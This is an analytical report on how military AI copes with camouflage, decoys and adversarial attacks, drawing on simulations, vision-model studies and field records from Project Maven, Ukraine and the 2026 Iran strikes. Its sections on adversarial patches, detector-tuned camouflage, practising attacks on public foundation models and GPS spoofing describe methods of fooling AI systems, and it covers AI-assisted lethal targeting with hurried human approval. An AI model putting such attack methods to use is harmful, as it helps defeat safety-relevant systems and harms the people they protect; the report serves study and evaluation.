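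Jingjie He's *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) lists four threats to AI that reads satellite images: data poisoning, evasion, inference and extraction. Evasion, which includes camouflage, decoys and jamming, alters what the model receives in use. Inference reveals what was in the training data, and extraction copies the model by studying its answers. Her later analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), cites research on all four threats and reports of strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea. Three of the six defenses in the 2025 paper concern people and planning: raising awareness, adapting risk management and preparing for failures.

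### Drone software written by general models

The September 2026 study in which Anthropic tested geolocation also included simulated drone flights. General models wrote flight software that had to guide a small drone to a vehicle marked in the first camera frame. After each launch, the model saw the result and could revise its software. Each model had 60 launches per setting, in five trials of twelve. The table shows how often the drone hit the vehicle:

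| Model that wrote the software | Parked, highly visible | Moving | Low contrast | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model consistently solved the settings in which the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Roadside clutter and changes of speed lowered Opus 5's hit rate from 47% to 30%. The rate was 8%, or about five hits in 60 launches, when the vehicle was a drab color, and drab paint is among the cheapest changes an opponent can make.

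Camouflage was less of an obstacle in a second test, in which the drone dropped simulated payloads. With a camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles, the typical payload landed within five meters on 53% of Mythos Preview's flights and 44% of Opus 5's. The hardest setting combined an uncamouflaged, weaving target with gusting wind. Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of those flights, and no other model succeeded on more than 7%, so in this test a natural condition, wind, reduced success more than camouflage did.

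Anthropic also tested navigation with unreliable GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. With a clean signal, software from every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a meter or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's software typically ended 15 to 20 meters away and came within five meters on about a third of flights. Software from the two Mythos models ended just under 30 meters away, and software from Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ended more than 100 meters away. All the models did poorly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position, and none succeeded in the hardest spoofing test.

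A slightly false signal is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks much like a good one. The Air Force program likewise gave no warning of its errors.

These simulations are weak evidence about how well pretrained vision models cope with camouflage, because the drones followed the vehicle with hand-written rules instead of such a model. Their failures do not show what a pretrained model would have recognized in the same images. The graphics were also much simpler than reality, which made the task easier in some ways but also made the vehicle easier to camouflage than it would be outdoors.

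Anthropic calls the results a floor because the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or a human partner. The models' failure on the camouflage settings is therefore weak evidence that a better-equipped team would also fail.

### Deceptive patterns and pretrained vision models

Other researchers have tested vision models directly, often with adversarial patches, which are patterns that a computer has adjusted to make a model give a wrong answer. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, a study involving the Belgian and Dutch military academies, fine-tuned four pretrained models to decide whether a picture showed a person. They then added patches to the pictures digitally:

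| Model | Pretraining data | Accuracy without a patch | People missed with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet, with labels | 99.4% | 66.4% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, a larger labeled collection | 99.4% | 40.0% |
| DINO | ImageNet, without labels | 95.8% | 99.97% |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion web photographs | 94.2% | 65.2% |

Of the two ViT models, which have the same design, the one with more pretraining data missed far fewer people. Cools and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied pretraining data make a model harder to deceive. DINOv3 does not fit this conclusion well. Its pretraining set was more than a thousand times the size of ImageNet, yet the model missed about as many people as the ViT with less pretraining data. Its result is also the least certain, because the paper gives its accuracy without a patch as 94% in one place and 81% in another.

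The patches were large, between 30% and 60% of the picture's size, and the team did not try plain patches for comparison, so some of the misses may have happened only because the patch hid the person. A control like the black bars Stein and colleagues used would have helped to check this.

A new type of model may look robust mainly because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches with natural noise and found that transformers, the network design behind most foundation models, resisted much better than convolutional networks, although they were still "not ready for the real world". But other researchers had designed these patches to fool three convolutional networks. When Cools and colleagues made patches for transformers, even the most resistant transformer missed 40% of people.

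The clearest comparison of ordinary camouflage with camouflage aimed at a model comes from Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University. The team edited photographs so that vehicles matched their surroundings. It then made a second version in which the pattern was also tuned to defeat Faster R-CNN, a narrow detector. The detector's average precision was:

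| Photographs | No camouflage | Blended with the surroundings | Blended and tuned against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the air | 98.3% | 84.8% | 22.9% |
| From the ground | 85.6% | 66.2% | 15.8% |

On the aerial pictures, a test with ordinary camouflage would have shown a loss of 13.5 points, while an opponent with a copy of the detector could cause a loss of 75. Standard noise-removal software recovered only a small part of the loss.

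The team then showed the tuned pictures to models that had played no part in the tuning:

| Model | Air, no camouflage | Air, tuned | Ground, no camouflage | Ground, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (narrow detector) | 97.4% | 32.3% | 88.3% | 30.2% |
| YOLOv8 (narrow detector) | 95.4% | 19.3% | 90.7% | 39.0% |
| General vision-language models | 96.3% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 31.8% |

The general models, Moondream2 and InternVL3, had the easier task because they only had to decide whether the picture contained a vehicle, while the detectors also had to locate it, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, broad pretraining gave the general models no visible protection, even though the pattern was designed to fool a different kind of model. Both general models are small and openly available, and the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

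Nearly all of this evidence is digital. For a physical test, the team projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. Faster R-CNN missed the vehicle in all 15 cases, but the camera stood beside the projector, so the test did not cover other viewing angles. A pattern tuned for one view may fail from another, so camouflage can suffer from distribution shift just as a detector can. The camouflage still worked, though, when the team pasted the vehicles into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons. The detector scored 38.2% on them, compared with 99.5% on the same vehicles without camouflage.

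### Public models as practice targets

An opponent doesn't need to extract a model that anyone can download. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) measured how much such access helps, using digital patches on pictures of uncrewed attack boats. The patches hid the boat in 18% to 29% of attempts when the attacker had practiced on a detector from the same family as the target, compared with 5% to 8% when the practice detector had a different design. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 pictures, so only the large difference between the two ranges means much.

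Many military systems could share a few public foundation models, which would make it easier for attackers to practise. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that attacks developed on a public model also worked on versions adapted with LoRA, but mostly failed on fully fine-tuned versions. In Inkawhich's radar experiments, however, LoRA preserved one model's accuracy on new viewing directions much better than full fine-tuning did. LoRA may therefore protect a model better against natural shift but leave it more exposed to deliberate attack. These attacks have limited use outside a computer, because resizing or flipping the image can defeat them.

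### Human error under deception

Defenders of military AI can reply that camouflage and decoys also fool people. A model's failure is not brittleness if a competent person would have failed too. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies on attack boats to make them look crewed. Such dummies can mislead both a lookout and a camera.

People also miss things that nobody has disguised. Reifschneider cites an experiment simulating security-camera surveillance, in which two thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were attending to. Experienced operators did no better than novices. Although the experiment studied attention rather than disguise, it is a good reason not to assume that a human observer would have caught what a model missed.

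A fair comparison would test trained analysts and models on the same deceptive pictures and measure how much accuracy each lost. None of these studies did this. Fang and colleagues asked people only which of three edited vehicles best matched the surroundings, and the questionnaire marked the vehicle's position, so the answers do not show whether anyone would have overlooked it. Stein and colleagues have no human results for the real foliage, nets and other coverings that lowered their detector's score by 30 points. People might also have confused the vehicles in that test, because six of the seven types shared features such as a turret, barrel and tracks.

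The reply is strongest for disguises and decoys that imitate something harmless or valuable. It is weaker for patterns aimed at a model's weaknesses, because a person may still see the vehicle plainly. Two human lookouts may also disagree about the same boat, whereas identical copies of a model will give the same answer to the same picture, so an opponent who finds a pattern that works can use it against every system running that model until somebody updates the model.

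### Combining sensors

A second sensor makes deception harder because the opponent has to find a condition that fools both at once, which shrinks the set $C$ in the formula above. Reifschneider's study shows how a second sensor can help even when one fails. A patch that hides a boat from the camera leaves it visible to radar, and the mismatch can trigger an alarm. None of the 420 patch attempts made the camera software label an attack boat as a harmless vessel.

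Physical disguise defeats this simple check, because both sensors still detect the boat even though the camera's label is wrong. Reifschneider therefore compared the label with the boat's movement. If the camera reports a recreational boat, software checks whether recreational boats normally approach the protected site at the observed speed. This comparison flagged 94% to 95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone.

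An attacker who knows about the checks can avoid them by approaching more slowly. From six nautical miles, the slower approach takes at least 31 minutes, against about 11 for an ordinary fast run. A late change of course can still reduce the warning to a minute or less. Reifschneider took the harmless part of each track from ships' transponder reports and simulated the attacks, so the checks still need a trial with real radar.

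False alarms may be the larger problem. Together, the two movement checks raised an alarm for 4.9% of harmless approaches, and for 12.3% of those by recreational boats. If one boat in a thousand were hostile (an invented figure) and the checks caught 95% of those, only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

Trials at sea also suggest that combining sensors works best when only one sensor is attacked. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, combined sources such as cameras, radar and ships' transponder signals. At best, their method reduced losses by 100% for successful patch attacks and spoofing, and by 35% for coordinated attacks on several inputs.

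The gain for camouflaged land vehicles is more modest. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, mounted three kinds of camera on a drone. One recorded heat, another recorded light in many narrow bands, and the third recorded polarization, which depends partly on surface material. The targets included metal and plastic tanks, and telling these apart is similar to telling real vehicles from decoys.

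| Method | Mean average precision | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Best single camera (polarization) | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Three cameras, images stacked together | 78.3% | 63.6% |
| Three cameras, separate detectors whose results are compared | 82.7% | 70.4% |

Even the best combination missed about three vehicles in ten. Three other methods of combining the cameras scored no higher than the best single camera, so adding sensors does not automatically help. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the polarization camera scored 73.8% in another test in the same paper.

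Sensors can also disagree when no one is attacking them. A pedestrian at night may appear clearly in a thermal image but not at all in a color one. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, warns that missing color evidence at night is not by itself a sign of deception. It concludes that comparing sensors reduces opportunistic attacks but is an incomplete defense against an attacker who controls the whole scene. An opponent preparing a decoy site would have that control, and time to add heaters and radar reflectors as well as paint.

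Adding sensors also brings back the shortage of data. Wang and colleagues had to collect 3,726 sets of matching images of just five kinds of vehicle, because no web-scale collection of such images exists. Paint and printed patterns give little protection against radar, but pretraining on web photographs helps least with radar images. A force that adds radar to make its systems harder to deceive will need more of its own data to train and test them.

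## Evidence from systems used in war

Armed forces have used image-recognition software and language models in several recent wars, against opponents who hide and in scenes that researchers did not stage. Reports from these wars could show what staged datasets leave out. But officials mostly report how many people use a system and how fast it works. They seldom report its accuracy and almost never compare two models on the same images.

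Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that in an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). He told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of the agency's year was how quickly it ran its models on new images, and that this delay had improved by 80%. Neither figure measures how accurate the models are. He was speaking only about unclassified figures, so the agency may have accuracy figures that it does not publish.

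A similar Pentagon figure comes from an Army exercise in which an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* objects that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

### Project Maven's detectors

The name Maven now covers several kinds of software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the computer-vision detectors from Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. The platform shows the detections on a map with other intelligence and lets users assign weapons to targets. Palantir later added language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The published accuracy figures are for the detectors.

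Much of what is public about Project Maven comes from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on it in 2026. She gave some figures in an interview with The Wire China. Others appear in two reviews of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* includes an early result, and *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats figures from Bloomberg.

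| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, Middle East | About 80% accuracy after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Figures reported in 2024 | About 60%, but 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | York |

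The first two rows could both be true, even of the same detector, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a drone films 100 people and vehicles, and a detector finds 80 of them but also mistakes 100 rocks and trees for people. It has found 80% of the people and vehicles, but 56% of its 180 detections are wrong. None of these sources specifies which kind of accuracy its percentages measure, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

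The drop in the Philippines is the clearest field evidence for the transfer objection. *Point, click, destroy* attributes it to the background, which was green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects also differed. As with the Air Force program that scored 25%, several things changed at once, and nobody has separated their effects.

In Ukraine, the detectors could not recognize tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so soldiers could not use them to assess damage. According to Manson, detectors trained in the Philippines failed in Ukraine as quickly as those trained in the desert.

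Maven's leaders had expected some trouble of this kind. UAS Vision quotes the project's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, describing a site where more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals made the video "just different enough" to matter. He wanted the team to refine the algorithm in the first five days of any deployment.

Only the 2024 figures include a human score. York gives them as the share of tanks identified correctly, while *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* applies the same 60% and 84% to objects in general. Neither gives the soldiers' score in snow, which is needed to test for brittleness. Most of the software's 30-point loss in snow would count as brittleness if the soldiers lost 5 points, but little of it would if they lost 25. Manson says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that comparing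 software with people was unfair, because software can search far more territory and leave people to check what it finds.

### Retraining during a war

The detectors' scores, which had fallen in Ukraine, began to recover after US forces collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the detectors. In a podcast interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes US officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms overnight. She gives no final figure for the recovery.

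By May 2022, about three months into the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing likely targets to Ukraine, according to Kraus. It sent 267 on its busiest day. The detectors were therefore useful, at least when people checked their output.

Three months may be too long to adapt detectors in another war. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, has said that enough uncrewed systems could hold off an invasion of Taiwan for a month. If detectors took as long to adapt there as they did in Ukraine, they would not be ready until after the month in which he needs them most. The US military also had an easier task in 2022 because the Russians left many vehicles in the open on one road. An opponent who had read about this would probably avoid doing the same.

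Retraining also required many labeled images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, and that the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. At that rate, the two dozen would have needed about 240,000 labeled images. Heslinga and colleagues, by contrast, used 360 photographs to train a foundation model to find and identify 15 types of vehicle. But these were ordinary web photographs, which are probably much easier to interpret than satellite images.

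False detections remained a problem even after retraining. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. At that rate, one pass over a strip of front 100 kilometers long and 10 kilometers deep (1,000 square kilometers) would produce 10,000 false detections. An analyst who took ten seconds to reject each one would need almost 28 hours. This could still be better than searching the whole area by eye, but a user couldn't tell without knowing how many real vehicles the software had found.

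The Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point, wrote that today's algorithms "cannot dependably generalize" beyond their training environment. Maven's record in 2022 supports that claim for narrow models but is weak evidence about foundation models, most of which came later. CSIS does not say whether any current Maven detector is built on a foundation model.

### Language models and the strikes on Iran

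Unlike its detectors, Maven's language models mostly answer analysts' questions, process documents and suggest courses of action. A former technology chief of Maven at NGA told Manson that the models can also analyze thousands of detections for patterns over time. An unnamed NGA official told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

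The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the decisions made after targets were found, not finding the targets through computer vision. Both accounts could be right if "generate" means compiling a list from detections and intelligence reports. The list would then include the detectors' errors.

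The figure of 1,000 counts strikes, whether or not they hit what the planners intended, so it does not measure the accuracy of target recognition. It is also not public how many of the targets were buildings that planners had known about for years, which need no recognition on the day of the strike, and how many were vehicles that somebody had to find.

Faster targeting can also produce more mistakes even when accuracy improves. In a hypothetical example, a force strikes 100 targets a day and 95% are correct, so it makes 5 mistakes a day. With software, it strikes 1,000 a day and 98% are correct, so it makes 20 mistakes a day.

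The first day's pace did not last. Kane and Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The often-repeated figure of 5,000 targets a day is therefore better read as an estimate of the system's capacity than as a record of its use in Iran.

People approved the targets, but their approvals are a poor measure of how accurate the detections were. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by benvanroo, the co-founder of a defense AI company, reports that an officer's rate rose from 30 targets an hour without Maven to 80 with it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A high approval rate may mean that the detections were good or that nobody had time to doubt them. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough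 to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Civilian deaths don't measure how well a system recognizes targets either, because a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill people nearby. They do matter for claims about precision. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, of nearly 1,700 civilians killed in Iran in the first 40 days.

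### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a munition hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. According to benvanroo, several independent investigations concluded that the United States was probably responsible. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval compound and had been part of it until a wall separated the two in about 2016.

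The cause is in dispute. Journalists and analysts soon asked whether Claude was responsible, and the Pentagon refused to confirm whether AI had helped select the school. benvanroo thinks a more likely cause is that the targeting data predated the wall, but he relied on public reports, and more were still coming in when he wrote.

If outdated data caused the error at Minab, the error does not show that a vision model failed to generalize. A detector could have recognized the building perfectly without showing who was inside. More varied training images would not have corrected the record, but re-examining the site might have. Software that compares new images with old ones could perhaps have flagged the wall.

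A language model may make this kind of error harder to notice. benvanroo points out that an analyst can see an empty field or a date of 2013 on a structured screen, but a language model that summarizes the same record in a confidently worded paragraph may leave the date out. He does not know whether this happened at Minab. Researchers could easily test for the problem by planting old entries in a set of records and counting how often a model warns the user about them. He also estimates that Claude improves the accuracy of each targeting decision by 5% to 8% at best, but this figure is his own illustration, not a measurement.

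### What the war in Ukraine supplies

The war in Ukraine has shown that fighting between large armies produces enormous numbers of images. York reports that Maven received far more data than people could sort and verify unaided, from sources ranging from satellites to Russian soldiers' Instagram feeds. In this war, at least, images were less scarce than labels and people to check them.

Labels had been a problem for Maven from the start. According to Manson, the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images out of frustration. It then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. NGA now has a labeling contract worth about $700 million. According to benvanroo, detectors trained by 2026 had used at least four million labeled military objects.

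Some of the data scarcity came from the military's own practices. When Maven began, it had access to several years of drone video stored in cupboards, but could not use the footage with its current systems. Later, when the team tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. A foundation model would not have solved either problem, because the military first needed to keep its recordings in a form it could use.

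Ukraine's own drones are weaker evidence about recognition than their success suggests. York reports that by April 2024 Ukraine had given some of its attack drones AI targeting and used them against Russian oil refineries. Attacks in the preceding weeks had disrupted 12% to 14% of Russia's refining capacity. An unnamed source told CNN that each aircraft carried a computer with satellite and terrain data, and that planners set the route in advance. Such a drone compares the ground below with a stored map, so it can navigate when an opponent jams its satellite signal.

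Narrow software should do well at recognizing a refinery, because a refinery is large and does not move, and planners can supply pictures of the right one before takeoff. The damage also depended on the number of drones launched, the air defenses and the warheads, so it can't be used to calculate the software's hit rate. The damage shows that a limited use of machine vision can work in war, but not that a drone can recognize a camouflaged howitzer it has never seen.

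Manson told Bateman that drones which find, identify and attack a target on their own are much harder to build than those used in Ukraine, many of which avoid jamming by trailing a fiber-optic cable. In her reporting on American efforts, she found that onboard target recognition "has not been successful". The reasons were only partly technical. Suppliers delivered algorithms late, the algorithms were hard to fit to many kinds of drone, and some companies preferred their own to Maven's. It is therefore unclear from her account whether the vision models themselves were good enough.

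### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Data from Ukraine should be of some use elsewhere, because many armies use the same Russian equipment, such as the T-72 tank. But the data come mainly from one region and one pair of opponents. None of these accounts describes a test outside Ukraine of a detector trained on Ukrainian data, so they provide no direct evidence of how well such training transfers.

The Pentagon then began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them, which suggests that it did not expect much transfer to the sea. *Point, click, destroy* mentions hundreds of thousands of inputs from ship and port cameras, infrared systems and other sources. One defense official said the United States was watching China's armed forces "all the time" to get training data.

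The team showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that recognized a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says that accuracy is still not where anyone would want it, despite the amount of data. On a drone boat with only one camera, a single drop of spray can interrupt tracking, and adding a second camera might help more with that than another million images would.

This collection took place in peacetime, which weakens the claim that useful military data appear only once a war begins. The data can teach a model what a destroyer looks like on an ordinary day, but not what China keeps hidden. Some US planners apparently intend to accept more errors at sea, which would not make the models more accurate. They expect that civilian ships will have had time to leave and that almost everything left in a given area will be hostile.

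### Models built for the military

Several companies are now trying to build AI specifically for war. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* describes Smack Technologies, which raised $32 million for what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". The company is building two sets of products. One works like general language models but is trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and the other is for remote battlefields. The Army is also developing models and tools for operational problems through Project Aria.

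Smack's co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, accepts the data objection almost unchanged. "There is no training set for World War Three, right?" he told reporters. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out decisions and receives a score for each. Smack relies on experts to judge which plans deserve a high score, because past data lack that knowledge.

This might work well for the parts of a plan that experts understand, such as the order in which aircraft must arrive. It could also teach a model its experts' shared mistakes about how the next war will go. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call this a problem of judgment, which better software does not remove.

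Markoff, who competes with the makers of commercial models, also says that these models cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that such a plan requires. But a general model does not have to do these calculations itself if it can pass them to a dedicated program, a possibility that benvanroo raises for ranking targets.

The case for running models without a connection to a data center is stronger. The largest commercial models run in the cloud, and an opponent can jam the link or attack the data center. Sherman Williams, who invests in defense startups, argues that troops are better off with a model that is, for illustration, 85% as capable but works on a poor network than with a stronger one they cannot reach. Defense One reports no test of any of these products against a general model, so it remains unclear whether military training data make them more accurate or only easier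 to use in the field.

Williams says that many of the startups adapt openly available models to classified settings rather than trying to compete with OpenAI on training. If so, a "military-specific" model is often a fine-tuned foundation model, with the same advantages and the same risk of losing robustness during fine-tuning.

### The shortage of tests

CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that the main obstacle is now the lack of good tests. Benchmarking studies on language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concern defense, and most of those deal with cyberattacks or biosecurity. Few cover military staff work, where information is incomplete and an opponent is trying to mislead.

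Its main proposal is the uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI:

$$U = s_{with} - s_{without}$$

Here $s$ is a score for the quality of the work. In the 2024 figures for Maven, soldiers scored 84% and the software about 60%, but neither number predicts how soldiers would do with the software. They might reach 90% because it points out vehicles they had missed, or fall to 75% because they trust its mistakes. A fair study would also give both groups the same amount of time, since speed is the main benefit officials report.

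Shoker and Dorsey also argue that a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse in a headquarters where people have seconds to check each answer. They want tests to include the operators, the screens, the chain of command and the pace of work. Such tests are expensive, and some of the staff who might help run them are gone. The Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

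Meanwhile, the Pentagon has tried to adopt models faster. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. In May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match, and that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

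Some formal testing exists. NGA has created criteria for accrediting models that work with images and maps, and MeriTalk reported that it had approved two, one of them in Maven. The agency has since invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That is three times as long as the deadline for deploying a new frontier model, although the two rules cover different kinds of software. An approval also applies only to the conditions in which the agency tested the model, so a detector that had passed in the desert would still have failed in the Philippines.

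Test data may not be scarcer than training data, because both often depend on the same labels. Suppose analysts in a new theater label 1,000 images in the first week. If they set aside 400 for testing, they can measure accuracy to within about five percentage points, but have only 600 left for training. A narrow model that needs 10,000 training images would be useless even if it trained on all 1,000. A foundation model might learn enough from the 600, and the analysts could use the other 400 to check whether it had.
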